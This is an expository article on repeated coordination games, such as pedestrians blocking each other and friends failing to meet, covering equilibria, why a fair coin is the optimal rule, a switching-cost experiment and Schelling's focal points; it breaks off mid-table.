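# Why pedestrians keep blocking each other and friends miss each other: coordination without communication

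## The two situations and the game they share

Two people walking towards each other on a pavement sometimes step to the same side, then both step to the other side, and block each other several times before they get past. Two friends who lose each other in a city without having agreed on a meeting place can fail in a similar way. One looks at the station while the other looks at the fountain, then each tries the other place and they miss each other again. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what several people do, model both situations as a repeated coordination game, in which the players want the same outcome, cannot talk, and try again after every failure.

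The pavement case has several names. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm call it the "pavement tango" in *Gradual Guaranteed Coordination in Repeated Win-Lose Coordination Games* (2020). Journalists have called it a "sidewalk dance" (Holohan, *Researchers explain that awkward sidewalk dance we all do — and hate*, 2018) and the "sidewalk salsa" (Munro, *The I’m-trying-to-get-around-you dance explained*, 2019). An older, joking name is "droitwich", which Douglas Adams and John Lloyd took from the English town for *The Meaning of Liff* (1983), a comic dictionary that gives new meanings to place names. They define it as a street dance in which two people "try politely to get out of each other's way", apologise, bump into each other and start again. Hinze Hogendoorn, a researcher on visual time perception whom Munro interviewed, attributes the repetition to delay. Each walker needs time to notice what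 the other is doing, so both can make the same correction at the same moment, and then do it again.

The problem unfolds more slowly when friends miss each other. Grant and Quiggin (1996), in *The Meeting Place Problem*, imagine someone who has arranged to meet a friend in Washington on a certain day but forgotten to fix a time or place. The Washington Monument is an obvious candidate, but so are the White House, the Capitol and the Lincoln Memorial. They also report from their own experience that people who lose a partner in a large public place alternate between waiting at an obvious spot and hurrying round as many such spots as they can. When the two finally meet, they usually find that both had been to several of the same spots at different times.

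### The game and its equilibria

The *players* in a game are the people who choose. A *strategy* is a player's plan for what to do, which in a game with a single choice is one of the options. A *payoff* is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for a player. Suppose Anna and Ben can each go to the station or to the fountain, and they care only about finding each other. Give each of them 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. In the table, Anna's payoff comes first and Ben's second.

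| | Ben: station | Ben: fountain |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna: fountain** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two numbers in every cell are equal, so whatever is good for Anna is equally good for Ben. This makes it a *pure coordination game*, where all players want the same outcome and succeed only if their choices fit together. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) uses the same table and defines such games as having no conflict of interest.

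A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both friends going to the station is an equilibrium, because if only one of them switched to the fountain, that person's payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Both going to the fountain is another. In a third, each tosses a fair coin to decide. If Ben does this, Anna meets him half the time wherever she goes, so she cannot do better than tossing a coin too. *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010) describes the same three equilibria for drivers choosing a side of the road.

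A *miss*, a round in which the choices don't fit together, is not an equilibrium. If Anna is at the station and Ben is at the fountain, either would gain by going to the other's location, provided the other stayed put. The definition of equilibrium considers only one player's change at a time. If both move, they swap places and miss again.

With m places, the table has m rows and m columns, with ones on the diagonal and zeroes everywhere else. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, call this a *choice matching game*. The players succeed only if they pick the same option, and nothing distinguishes the m options at the start. Two people who pick at random match with probability 1/m, which is the lowest chance of success for random play in any game of this size, if we exclude options that can never succeed. Each remaining option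 must succeed with at least one of the other player's options, so at least m of the m × m pairs must be successful, and the choice matching game has exactly m. Matching is harder with more people. Three friends choosing at random among four places all pick the same one with probability 1/16.

### Passing as a matching game

Walkers pass each other by going to different sides of the pavement, whereas friends meet by going to the same place. This difference comes only from how the options are named. Suppose Anna walks east and Ben walks west, and each chooses between "my left" and "my right". Anna's left is the north side of the pavement and Ben's left is the south side, so they pass each other if they both choose left or both choose right.

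| | Ben: my left (south) | Ben: my right (north) |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: my left (north)** | they pass | both north: blocked |
| **Anna: my right (south)** | both south: blocked | they pass |

The two pedestrians pass when they choose the same word and block each other when they choose different ones. Scoring a pass as 1, 1 and a block as 0, 0 gives the same table as for the station and the fountain. Kuusisto and Rönnholm therefore treat the pavement tango as the choice matching game with two options.

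A choice here is a position, not a movement, so if Anna steps to her left and stays there, she has chosen "my left" twice. Suppose that in the first round she goes left and Ben goes right, so that both stand on the north side. If both then switch, both stand on the south side, and play has moved from the top right cell of the table to the bottom left. The same move occurs in the friends' table if one friend starts at the station, the other starts at the fountain, and they swap places. In either situation, the pair would have succeeded in the second round if only one of them had switched.

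The renaming works because a pavement has two sides. With three options, renaming could not turn one game into the other, because six of the nine possible pairs of choices succeed when Anna and Ben must choose different lanes, but only three succeed when they must choose the same place.

*Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2017) draws the same parallel, but with cars instead of pedestrians. Its examples of pure coordination games include two cars that must swerve on a narrow street and a group of people who have lost each other in a city. *Coordination game in bidirectional flow* (2017), a study of crowds, applies the idea to pedestrians in two opposing streams, who have to adjust by trial and error when they swerve in conflicting directions.

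### Why knowing the equilibria does not help

Anna can write down the whole table, find every equilibrium and still not know where to go. Her best place is wherever Ben goes. Ben will go wherever he expects Anna, so she has to work out what he expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), describes this regress with a man who has lost his wife in a department store, and who gets nowhere by asking only what he would do in her position, since she is busy asking what she would do in his. If Anna and Ben both expect the station, and expect each other to expect it, all their expectations come true. The same holds for the fountain. Both sets of beliefs are perfectly consistent, and nothing in the payoffs favours either. (Schelling's own answer was that people often find a *focal point*, an option that stands out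 to both of them.)

Consideration for the other person is not enough to solve this problem. Goyal and Janssen argue that in a pure coordination game, each player can reasonably count on the other's good will. Each can therefore think as a member of a team, asking which pair of strategies would be best for both of them and then doing their own part in it. This works when there is one best pair, but here there are two. Anna may go to the station while Ben goes to the fountain, and they miss each other even though both mean well. On a pavement, good manners can even cause the problem, since a walker who rudely kept straight on would leave the other only one adjustment to make.

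Two people separated in a shopping mall have a good plan available, in which one stands still and the other searches. Their difficulty is that, as Weber points out in *The Rendezvous Problem*, they have no way of deciding who should do which.

Real cases can contain some conflict. Schelling also considers parachutists who must find each other but dislike walking, so each would prefer a meeting place close by. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) deals with pedestrians who each have a private preference about which way to go after the encounter. But pedestrians also block each other when neither cares which side they take.

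### Where the model comes from

Schelling's book, first published in 1960, is the usual starting point. John Nash had by then proved that every game with finitely many options has an equilibrium, according to the background paper for the Nobel Prize (2005) in economics, which Schelling shared with Robert Aumann. Schelling turned from games of pure opposition, such as chess, to situations in which people's interests partly or wholly coincide. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis based an account of social convention on such situations. The opening of Lewis's book, reprinted in 2016 as *Convention (an excerpt on coordination and higher-order expectations)*, includes the use of language among what Lewis calls coordination problems. One of its examples is two people who want to meet and don't mind where. In 1976 the mathematician Steve Alpern asked how two people who cannot see each other should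 search to meet soonest. *Rendezvous Search* (Alpern, 2002) surveys this problem.

The economists Crawford and Haller made repetition a subject of its own in *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990). They asked how players with identical preferences should play a repeated coordination game, and how they could use earlier rounds to coordinate in later ones. Kuusisto and Rönnholm credit them with introducing what amounts to the two-player choice matching game, among the examples at the end of that paper. Goranko and colleagues (2020) give both everyday cases, people looking for each other among several meeting places and people caught in a pavement tango, as canonical examples of the repeated games they study.

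### Rounds, memory and what the players can see

In the basic model, players choose simultaneously in a series of *rounds*. After a miss they choose again, remembering everything they have observed so far. Play stops at the first success. In most work on repeated games, including that of Crawford and Haller, players instead collect payoffs every round, so they have to stay coordinated once they have matched. Two people who have got past each other on a pavement have no further problem to solve, so the natural measure of how well they did is the number of rounds they needed.

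Dividing the game into rounds fits the pavement fairly well because, with the delay Hogendoorn describes, a walker who has begun to step sideways has committed to a side before seeing the other's step. Rounds fit the friends less well, since Grant and Quiggin's couples visited the same spots at different times and were not moving in sync. In the model, arriving after the other person has left counts as a miss.

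The players must also know what game they are playing. Goyal and Janssen assume that the rules of the game and the players' rationality are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Goranko and colleagues require common belief, which is slightly weaker, in the structure of the game, the shared goal and the players' rationality. The higher levels affect what players can expect of each other. If Anna knows that Ben wants to meet, but suspects that he thinks she has gone home, she can no longer expect him to go to a likely meeting place.

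The players also cannot send messages. If Anna and Ben could phone each other, they would simply agree on a place, as Goranko and colleagues noted in 2017. Instead, they can learn only from each other's choices. This assumption is the least realistic one for pedestrians. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* observes that walkers often show which way they mean to go by a glance, a tilt of the head or a slight movement, and that the side on which they pass depends on these signals. The model therefore describes encounters in which the signals are missing or come too late, which are presumably a small share of all encounters but the ones people remember.

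What a player can learn from a miss depends on what she can see. Under *complete visibility* every player sees what all the others chose in each round. Goranko and colleagues give the pavement tango as their example, since each walker can see which side the other has taken. Under *minimal visibility* each player sees only her own choices and whether the round succeeded, which is roughly the position of friends wandering about a city. (For larger groups there is an intermediate case, in which players see only those whose current choices fit with their own. With two players it adds nothing, because seeing the other person already means success.)

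When two friends have only two places to meet, each can work out where the other went. If Anna waits at the station and Ben does not turn up, he must have been at the fountain, and Ben can infer in the same way that she was at the station. They therefore know the full history of play, as two walkers who can see each other do, so the two situations match in what the players know as well as in their payoffs. With a third place, the friends know less than the walkers. If Ben is not at the station, he may have been at the fountain or the museum, and Anna cannot tell which.

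## Why the failure can repeat without end

Anna and Ben have arranged to meet at "the café by the park", but the park turns out to have two, one on the east side and one on the west. Both belong to the same chain, and neither is closer, larger or better known than the other. Neither friend has brought a phone. Anna goes to the east café and Ben goes to the west one. They miss each other this first time by bad luck, but the later misses come from how they reason.

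| Round | Anna thinks | Ben thinks | Where they go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'll try the east café." | "I'll try the west café." | Anna east, Ben west |
| 2 | "He must be at the west café. He'll wait for me there, so I'll go." | "She must be at the east café. She'll wait for me there, so I'll go." | Anna west, Ben east |
| 3 | "We both moved and passed each other in the park. This time I'll stay and let him come." | "We both moved and passed each other in the park. This time I'll stay and let her come." | Anna west, Ben east |
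| 4 | "We both waited. Someone has to move, and he seems set on waiting, so I'll go." | "We both waited. Someone has to move, and she seems set on waiting, so I'll go." | Anna east, Ben west |

After four rounds they are back where they started. Each thought is a sensible response to the previous round, and each would have worked if the other friend had thought something different. Thinking harder does not help, because if Anna notices that her reasoning keeps failing and does the opposite of what it recommends, Ben can do the same with his.

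The argument assumes that Anna and Ben reason alike, so they reach the same conclusion from the same information. It also assumes that nothing they can both see distinguishes the two cafés or singles out one friend as the one who should move. Finally, they act at the same time, so neither can see the other's decision before deciding. Any rule that gives Anna one definite move therefore gives Ben the same move. Either both stay or both switch, and they end up at different cafés, because they can meet only if one stays and the other switches. A more complicated rule, such as "stay twice, then switch once", only makes the pattern longer, because both friends follow it in step.

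When two pedestrians block each other and both switch sides, they block each other again (the "pavement tango"). If both stay where they are, they stand face to face, each waiting for the other to go round.

### Structural equivalence and structural protocols

Proving this argument requires an exact definition of when two choices count as "the same move". *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2020) defines this using *renamings*. A renaming relabels the options and may also exchange the players. Pairs of choices that succeeded before must still succeed afterwards, and the record of who chose what in each round must still be correct. Two choices are *structurally equivalent* if some renaming turns one into the other. Each choice belongs to a particular player, so "Anna goes east" and "Ben goes east" are different choices.

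Before the first round, all four choices in the café example are structurally equivalent. Swapping the cafés' names turns "Anna goes east" into "Anna goes west", and swapping the friends' names turns it into "Ben goes east". After the first miss, with Anna in the east and Ben in the west, neither swap works alone, because either one would make the record wrongly show Anna in the west and Ben in the east. Making both swaps together leaves the record correct. The double swap turns "Anna goes east" into "Ben goes west", which are the two ways of staying, and "Anna goes west" into "Ben goes east", which are the two ways of switching.

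A *structural protocol* is a rule of play that treats structurally equivalent choices alike and ignores names and roles. It can depend on the whole history, including the order of past choices. It can also use chance, in which case it gives equivalent choices the same probability.

Without the restriction, the rule "everybody goes to the east café" would guarantee success in the first round, as Kuusisto and Rönnholm point out. But that rule only helps people who have already settled on it, and Anna and Ben have not. Goranko and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that rational players without communication or conventions should be indifferent between structurally equivalent choices. Crawford and Haller reached a similar constraint from players' uncertainty about how their partners will respond to a game with several equilibria. This uncertainty limits how far players can make their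 choices depend on each other's.

No structural protocol can guarantee success with two options. To see why, suppose the friends have missed in every round so far. In each of those rounds they were at different cafés, so exchanging the friends and the cafés together leaves the record of every round correct, however many rounds there have been. "Anna goes east" is therefore still structurally equivalent to "Ben goes west". Let p be the probability that the protocol gives to "Anna goes east" in the next round. It must give the same probability p to "Ben goes west", which leaves 1 − p for "Anna goes west" and for "Ben goes east". The friends choose independently, so they miss with Anna in the east and Ben in the west with probability p², and the other way round with probability (1 − p)². Their total chance of a miss is

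p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

The chance of a miss is never less than 1/2. If p is 0 or 1, as it is under any rule that names a definite move, a miss is certain. Since the same calculation applies after every miss, another miss can always follow. The *guaranteed coordination time*, the number of rounds within which success is certain, is therefore infinite.

### Four options, six options and so on

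Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove the same result for every even number of options. Suppose, for example, that there are four cafés, and Anna starts at the north one and Ben at the south one. If both return to the cafés already tried, they may repeat their choices or swap them, and they miss each other either way. If both go to an untried café, they have no way to tell the two remaining cafés apart, so one may go east and the other west. All four cafés have then been visited, and they form two pairs, north with south and east with west. If we swap the friends and also swap the cafés within each pair, the record of who went where stays correct. Every choice open to Anna is now structurally equivalent to a choice of Ben's at a different café, so they can still miss each other in every later round.

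With a larger even number of options, each miss between structurally equivalent choices uses up either two untried options or none. The number of untried options therefore stays even, and the players may never reach a point where exactly one is left for both to pick. With an odd number of options they can reach that point, which is why *loop avoidance* works. Under this rule, which applies to the problem of several meeting places, players avoid choices that could leave the game with the same symmetries as before.

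The proof assumes that each player sees what the other chose. Players who see only their own choices cannot do any better, because players who see both choices could follow the same rule and ignore the extra information.

With four cafés, the friends may miss each other because one happens to return to a tried café while the other goes to an untried one. Their histories then no longer mirror each other, and they can use the difference in the next round. They cannot make sure that such a miss will happen, which is why the guarantee fails. In the pavement tango, which has only two options, this kind of miss is impossible. Every miss leaves Anna and Ben as alike as they were before, so they learn nothing from it.

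### People differ, and pavements have a left and a right

An obvious objection to the premise that the players reason alike is that real people differ. Goranko and colleagues show that two players who differ in patience can coordinate, because the less patient one moves while the other is still waiting. They think many real pavement tangos end this way. They also point out that two equally patient players could start moving in lock-step and possibly never coordinate.

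Differences between people help only if they lead to different moves at the right moment. Anna may be bold and Ben shy, but if Anna steps across because she likes to take the initiative, and Ben steps across to get out of her way, they still block each other. Strangers also cannot plan around a difference that neither of them can see. To let the more impatient person go first, they have to know which of them that is. The remaining conclusion is that no definite rule can be good advice for everyone in this position, because the rule fails if both people follow it.

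The premise that the options are indistinguishable looks even weaker. Both walkers can tell the pavement's left from its right, and most pairs of meeting places differ in size, fame or distance. The proof does not apply to people who share a label and expect each other to use it. Focal points and conventions both depend on such shared labels and expectations.

However, a label only helps if both people use it in the same way. Suppose that one café is larger and the other is nearer to the station. Anna picks the larger one, Ben picks the nearer one, and they miss. Each now knows that the other had a different idea of what was obvious. If both are considerate, they switch cafés and miss again. The labels are still there, but by deferring to each other's idea, the friends have returned to a symmetrical position. Something similar can happen when a visitor who is used to keeping right meets a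 local who is used to keeping left. The argument is stronger for people who are already blocking each other, because the miss itself is evidence that they were not using a label in the same way.

Nobody moves in exact unison. Anna may begin her step a fraction of a second before Ben. If her lead is shorter than the reaction delay that Hogendoorn describes, the two steps still count as simultaneous. If Ben notices in time, he can stay where he is and they pass.

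Walkers can pause to see what the other person does, but then they have to choose how long to pause. If both follow a rule such as "wait one second, then step across," their timing is symmetric too, and they block each other again. In practice, two people rarely wait for exactly the same time, and these small differences break the symmetry, as a coin toss does in the next part of the argument.

### Letting chance decide

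The remaining way out is to give up the idea of a definite move. Suppose that after each miss, Anna and Ben each switch with probability s and stay with probability 1 − s, independently of each other. They succeed if Anna switches and Ben stays, which has probability s(1 − s), or if Ben switches and Anna stays, which has the same probability. The chance of success in a round is therefore 2s(1 − s). When an event has the same chance q in every round, it takes 1/q rounds on average to happen, so the expected further wait after a miss is

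1 / (2s(1 − s)) rounds.

The chance that the pair is still failing after k more rounds is (1 − 2s(1 − s))^k. The table gives this chance for several values of s.

| Chance of switching after a miss | Success per round | Average further wait | Still failing after 5 more rounds | Still failing after 10 more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 rounds | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 2.4 rounds | 6.6% | 0.4% |
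| 0.9 | 18% | 5.6 rounds | 37% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 2% | about 50 rounds | 90% | 82% |
| 0 or 1 | 0% | infinite | 100% | 100% |

The formula gives the same result for s as for 1 − s, so two people who each switch one time in ten get stuck for as long as two who each switch nine times in ten, although the first pair looks stubborn and the second looks polite.

People do not need to randomise accurately, because moderate departures from a fair coin lengthen the wait only slightly. For any probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the average wait is at most 2.4 rounds. Only strong habits produce very long runs. In the model, two pedestrians must each be almost certain to switch sides to keep blocking each other for fifty rounds. Shorter runs can happen by chance, and even with fair coins, one miss in eight is followed by at least three more.

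A long run of failures is also a reason to suspect a strong habit. Five further failures are about twelve times as likely if both people switch with probability 0.9 as if both toss coins. Someone who notices this is safer tossing a coin from then on than standing firm, because the other person may have noticed it too, and if both stand firm they are still stuck.

Only one of them has to do so. Suppose that Anna switches with probability a and Ben with probability b. Exactly one of them switches with probability

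a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

If a is 1/2, this comes to (1 − b)/2 + b/2, which is 1/2 whatever b is. Whether Ben stays or goes, exactly one of Anna's two moves brings them together, and she picks that move half the time. The average wait is therefore 2 rounds whether Ben always stays, always switches, or follows some elaborate pattern based on past rounds, as long as he cannot predict her coin. Anna could do better than the coin if she knew Ben's habit. If she were sure that he would switch, for example, she could stay where she was and meet him in the next round.

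For the same reason, fixed differences between people work less well than random choice. Suppose half the people in a town always stay after a miss and the other half always switch. When two of them block each other, there is a one-half chance that they are of different types and pass in the next round. If they are of the same type, they never pass. If they instead flipped coins to decide whether to stay or switch, they would have a new chance to pass in every round.

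### Why the fair coin is the best rule

The *expected coordination time* is the average number of rounds until success, counting the first attempt as round 1. Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that with two options, the shortest possible expected coordination time is 2 rounds, and that the fair coin is the only structural protocol that achieves it.

Their proof compares pairs of choices that belong to the same player and whose symmetry with the other player's choices has survived, such as Anna's staying and Anna's switching. If a protocol gives the two choices different probabilities, replacing both with their average makes it strictly faster. With two options this comes down to the function 2p(1 − p), which has its highest value, 1/2, at p = 1/2 and is lower everywhere else. No structural protocol can therefore succeed more than half the time in any round. At least half of all pairs are still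 apart after one round, at least a quarter after two, at least an eighth after three. Adding up the chances that each round will be needed gives an expected time of at least

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

Flipping a fair coin each round reaches this limit. A rule that uses other odds after any miss that can occur has a lower chance of success in the next round, so it takes longer on average.

With a fair coin, the further wait after a miss also averages 2 rounds, because a miss leaves the pair in the same position as at the start. Under other rules, the expected coordination time and the further wait after a miss differ. If the first choice is random and s is 0.9 from then on, half of the pairs succeed immediately and the rest need another 5.6 rounds on average, so the expected coordination time is about 3.8 rounds. If s is 0.99, it is about 26.

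It also matters that there is only one best rule. Goyal and Janssen examined Crawford and Haller's theory and argued that individual rationality is not enough to ensure that perfectly rational players learn to coordinate. If several rules are equally good, the players have to coordinate on a rule before they can coordinate on a place. Kuusisto and Rönnholm accept that some convention is needed in such cases. But with two options only one structural protocol is best, so they argue that rational players should adopt it without agreeing on it first.

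This second coordination problem does arise in many longer games. In *Breaking the Symmetry*, Bhaskar (1997) studies repeated games in which players do well only by taking different roles. The players have to randomise until their actions happen to differ, then follow a convention that uses this difference to assign roles. Games of pure coordination have many such conventions, and choosing among them is another coordination problem. A slight conflict of interest can help, because it often leaves a single best convention. Anna and Ben avoid the problem of choosing a convention because they stop as soon as they meet.

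Randomising reduces the probability of endless failure to zero, but it doesn't guarantee success by any particular round. This result depends on the two coin tosses being independent. Kuusisto and Rönnholm mention the case of two computers that use the same pseudorandom number generator, a program that produces a sequence of numbers that looks random but is completely determined by its starting value. If both machines run through the same sequence, they switch in exactly the same rounds and may never coordinate, even though each machine's choices look random on their own.

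### An experiment in which switching costs money

In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, a working paper from April 2024, Ballard and Boosey tested whether people actually randomise after a miss. Their subjects were 266 students at Florida State University, who took part online in pairs and could not communicate. One member of each pair was always on either green or purple, and the other on either blue or orange. Each colour was compatible with exactly one of the partner's two colours, but the students did not know which, and they never learned which colour their partner was on. Since the partners had no colours in common, they could not aim for the same one, and there was no focal point.

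In each round a student could keep their current colour, switch to the other, or enter a number from 0 to 100, called a *switching rule*, which set the percentage chance that the computer would switch for them. This let the experimenters see the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from strings of choices. After each round, both students saw who had switched and whether the round had succeeded. Every game lasted at least ten rounds. Each student played four or five games, and partners were randomly rematched between games.

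The payoffs differ from those in the basic model, because play continued after a success and the students earned points in every round. In one half of the experiment, compatible colours always earned each player 190 points and incompatible ones 120. A player who switched lost 0, 10 or 30 points, depending on the group. In the other half, compatible colours succeeded only half the time. The same three deductions applied, so there were six versions of the game in all. When switching loses points, the players' interests partly conflict, because exactly one of them should switch after a miss and each would prefer it to be the other.

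For players who know that they have just missed, Ballard and Boosey give the predicted chance of switching in a revised version of the paper:

s = ½ × (1 − c(1 − 0.5δ) / (1 + 0.5δc)).

Here c is the cost of switching as a share of the 70 points that compatibility adds, and δ, the chance that the game goes on for another round, was 0.9. The formula gives 50 per cent with no cost, the same as a fair coin, 46.3 per cent with a cost of 10 points, and 40.1 per cent with a cost of 30 points. With these values, the waiting-time formula gives average waits of 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 rounds. In theory, even the higher cost should hardly delay the players, though it gives each of them a reason to hold back.

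In the games where compatible colours always succeeded, all three groups switched less on average in the first round than the theory predicted. The theory predicted some switching at every cost because the students knew that their starting colours had a one in three chance of being compatible. In the first game, 36 per cent of students chose to stay for certain when switching was free, 50 per cent when it cost 10 points, and 76 per cent when it cost 30. Some may have been too optimistic about their starting colours. Others may have wanted to wait, since one round was enough to show whether the colours were compatible.

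When a pair knew they had missed and had not yet succeeded, their behaviour was much closer to the theory. The average switching rule was about 50 when switching was free and fell as the cost rose. It was slightly lower than predicted in the two groups that had to pay. According to the revised version, these students overwhelmingly chose a probability rather than a definite move.

This is good evidence that people can handle the problem by randomising when they have a way to do so, in this case a box for typing a percentage. It is weaker evidence about what they do on a pavement, where they have no such aid. Each version of the game had only four to eight fully independent groups, and Ballard and Boosey warn that this may limit the statistical power of their tests.

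Endless failure was very rare. Of the 259 pairings in which compatible colours always succeeded, all but one succeeded at least once. If everyone had tossed fair coins, about one pairing in a thousand would have missed ten times in a row, so one such failure among 259 is not surprising.

When compatible colours succeeded only half the time, about 93 per cent of 252 pairings had at least one success. These students had a harder problem because a failure no longer proved that their colours were incompatible. Friends would have a similar problem if they could overlook each other in a crowded café. If a player starts with a one in three chance of being compatible and sees a failure after both players remain, the player should lower that chance only to one in five. In the revised version, Ballard and Boosey report that the students' switching depended strongly on how many failures they had just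 had in a row. They often switched even when their colours were more likely than not to be compatible.

Some pairs also lost a match they had already found. Among pairs that reached compatible colours in the games without this uncertainty, 64 per cent stayed on them for the rest of the game when switching was free, 46 per cent when it cost 10 points, and 74 per cent when it cost 30. Pairs usually lost a match because one player switched and the other did not. This put them on incompatible colours again, but they behaved differently from pairs who had missed each other in the ordinary way. When switching was free, the player who had stayed put chose to remain with certainty in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for the player who had broken the match. When switching cost 30 points, the figures were 83 and 61 per cent.

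The students seem to have expected the person who caused the problem to put it right. Ballard and Boosey note that after one player has switched and the pair has failed, one could argue that this player should switch back, but also that it would be fairer for the partner to switch next time. The theory favours neither argument. Many students nevertheless acted on the first one. They could not use the colours to tell the two players apart, but they could use the earlier switch, which both players had seen.

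## Focal points: how people match choices without talking

Two people who toss coins need two rounds on average, but many pairs who have lost each other meet at the first attempt. Schelling thinks that the couple separated in the department store will probably find each other without having agreed on a meeting place. Each of them looks for a place so obvious that the other must be thinking of it too. It might be the lost property office, as a kind of joke, or the spot they would have chosen if they had discussed it beforehand. If they both see a sign advising separated customers to meet at the information booth, they will go there because each expects the other to follow the sign, even if neither likes the booth.

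The booth is a focal point because it stands out to all players, so each can expect the others to choose it. *Salience* means standing out, through a label, a position or a past event. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, represent salience as a function S that gives every equilibrium a score of zero or more, and the focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score. They add that a game has a unique focal point only under strong assumptions, for instance that the players share the same function and break ties in the same way. If Anna scores the bakery highest and Ben scores the fountain highest, neither place is a focal point, even though each is salient to at least one of them.

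### Schelling's questions

Schelling tried a set of puzzles on what he called an "unscientific sample" of respondents. In the best known, you have to meet someone in New York City, but nobody has told you where, the two of you haven't agreed on a place, and you can't contact each other. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Schelling also told respondents the date of the meeting but not the hour, and when he asked them to guess the exact minute, nearly all chose noon.

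| Task, in which respondents had to match others | Answers |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Circle one of six numbers, starting with 7, 100 and 13 | 37 of 41 circled one of those three, with 7 slightly ahead of 100 |
| Tick one of 16 squares in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the top left, and all but 3 of the rest ticked a square on the same diagonal |
| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
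| Name an amount of money | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
| Divide $100 into two piles, A and B | 36 of 41 divided it equally |
| Choose where to meet another parachutist on a map | 7 of 8 chose the bridge |

A popular answer is not quite the same thing as a successful meeting, since both people have to give it. If 55 per cent of people go to Grand Central, two of them both go there only about 30 per cent of the time. Later experimenters therefore use a *coordination index*, the chance that two people drawn at random from the group have made the same choice. With n people, of whom m₁ choose option 1, m₂ choose option 2 and so on, the index is the sum of all the terms

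mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For heads or tails this gives (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or 75 per cent, against 50 per cent for random choice. For the grid it is at least 34 per cent, more than five times the 1 in 16 expected from random ticking. For the six numbers, two respondents would have matched only around 30 per cent of the time, because although nine in ten chose from the same three numbers, their choices were split among those three.

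The samples were small, with 42 people answering the coin question and eight using that map. Schelling says the New York answers may partly reflect where the respondents lived. They were in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there arrive at Grand Central. He also did not ask a separate group to answer the same questions without trying to match. Perhaps most people say "heads" whenever they are asked to name a side of a coin, in which case the 36 could have agreed without thinking about their partners.

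### Three ways for an option to stand out

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguish three kinds of salience. An option has *primary salience* for Anna if it comes to her mind first. It has *secondary salience* for her if she expects it to come to Ben's mind first. It has *Schelling salience* if it follows from a rule for choosing that would make their choices match if both used it.

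The three often coincide, as they probably do for Grand Central, but they can point to three different places. Suppose Anna and Ben have lost each other in a town where they might meet at the bookshop, the fountain or the stadium. Anna spends her Saturdays in the bookshop and Ben spends his at the stadium, and each knows this about the other.

| What each goes by | Anna | Ben | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
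| Primary salience | bookshop | stadium | they miss |
| Secondary salience | stadium | bookshop | they miss |
| Schelling salience | fountain | fountain | they meet |

If both friends go to the first place that comes to mind, each waits at their own usual spot. If each thinks one step further and goes to the other's usual spot, they swap places, just as two pedestrians do when both step aside. Another step ("he'll expect me to come to the stadium, so he'll go to the bookshop") sends each back to their own spot, and further steps only alternate between these two outcomes. The rule "go to the place that is neither yours nor mine" takes both to the fountain, even though neither thought of it first.

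Other rules would work just as well. Alphabetical order, for example, would send both of them to the bookshop. Anna therefore still has to guess which rule Ben will use. What she gains is that few rules are likely to occur to both of them, and fewer still pick out exactly one place. (The same scheme now serves for machines. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sorts the stated reasoning of language models, the systems behind chatbots, into these three kinds and a fourth, higher-order salience, for longer chains of expectation.)

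### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Experimenters vary the instructions to find out which kind of salience people use. They ask people to pick any option they like (to measure primary salience), guess what somebody else picked (to measure secondary salience), or choose the same option as a partner. If people agree more when trying to match than when merely picking, shared tastes alone cannot explain the agreement.

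Mehta and colleagues made this comparison using questions like Schelling's, under controlled conditions and with money at stake. People who were trying to match succeeded much more often than chance would predict. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) cite the study as one of several that established how effective salient labels are in pure coordination games.

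Mehta, Starmer and Sugden later ran a larger comparison with Nicholas Bardsley, published in 2010. They asked about 50 people in Amsterdam 14 multiple-choice questions, and about 50 in Nottingham another 14. One Amsterdam question offered Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Mannheim is the only one that is not a capital, and by far the least famous. When people guessed what somebody else had picked, 17 per cent said Mannheim, but 44 per cent chose it when they tried to match a partner. Many of them evidently chose Mannheim because it was the odd one out, without expecting it to be on anyone's mind, which is an example of Schelling salience.

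A Nottingham question had the same structure, with Calais as the odd one out beside Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Players there ignored Calais and favoured Paris, which drew 51 per cent of the guesses and 61 per cent of the attempts to match. These percentages imply that two Amsterdam players would have matched at least a quarter of the time and two Nottingham players about two-fifths of the time, compared with one-fifth by chance. A player from one group would have done badly if paired with a player from the other.

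Bardsley and colleagues took the two results as a sign of skill, since most people in each city had settled on the same way of finding the focal point. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) are less impressed in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. They offered students at the University of California, San Diego, five dollars for choosing the same item as a partner from a set of three. Every set held two American presidents and one Chinese city, so the city was always the odd one out, but the sets differed in how famous the items were. The students received the items on cards and shuffled them before choosing, so that nobody could use "the first on the list" as a rule.

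| Items | Share choosing each when trying to match | Chance that two students match |
|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 21%, 15%, 64% | 47% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 33%, 29%, 38% | 33% |
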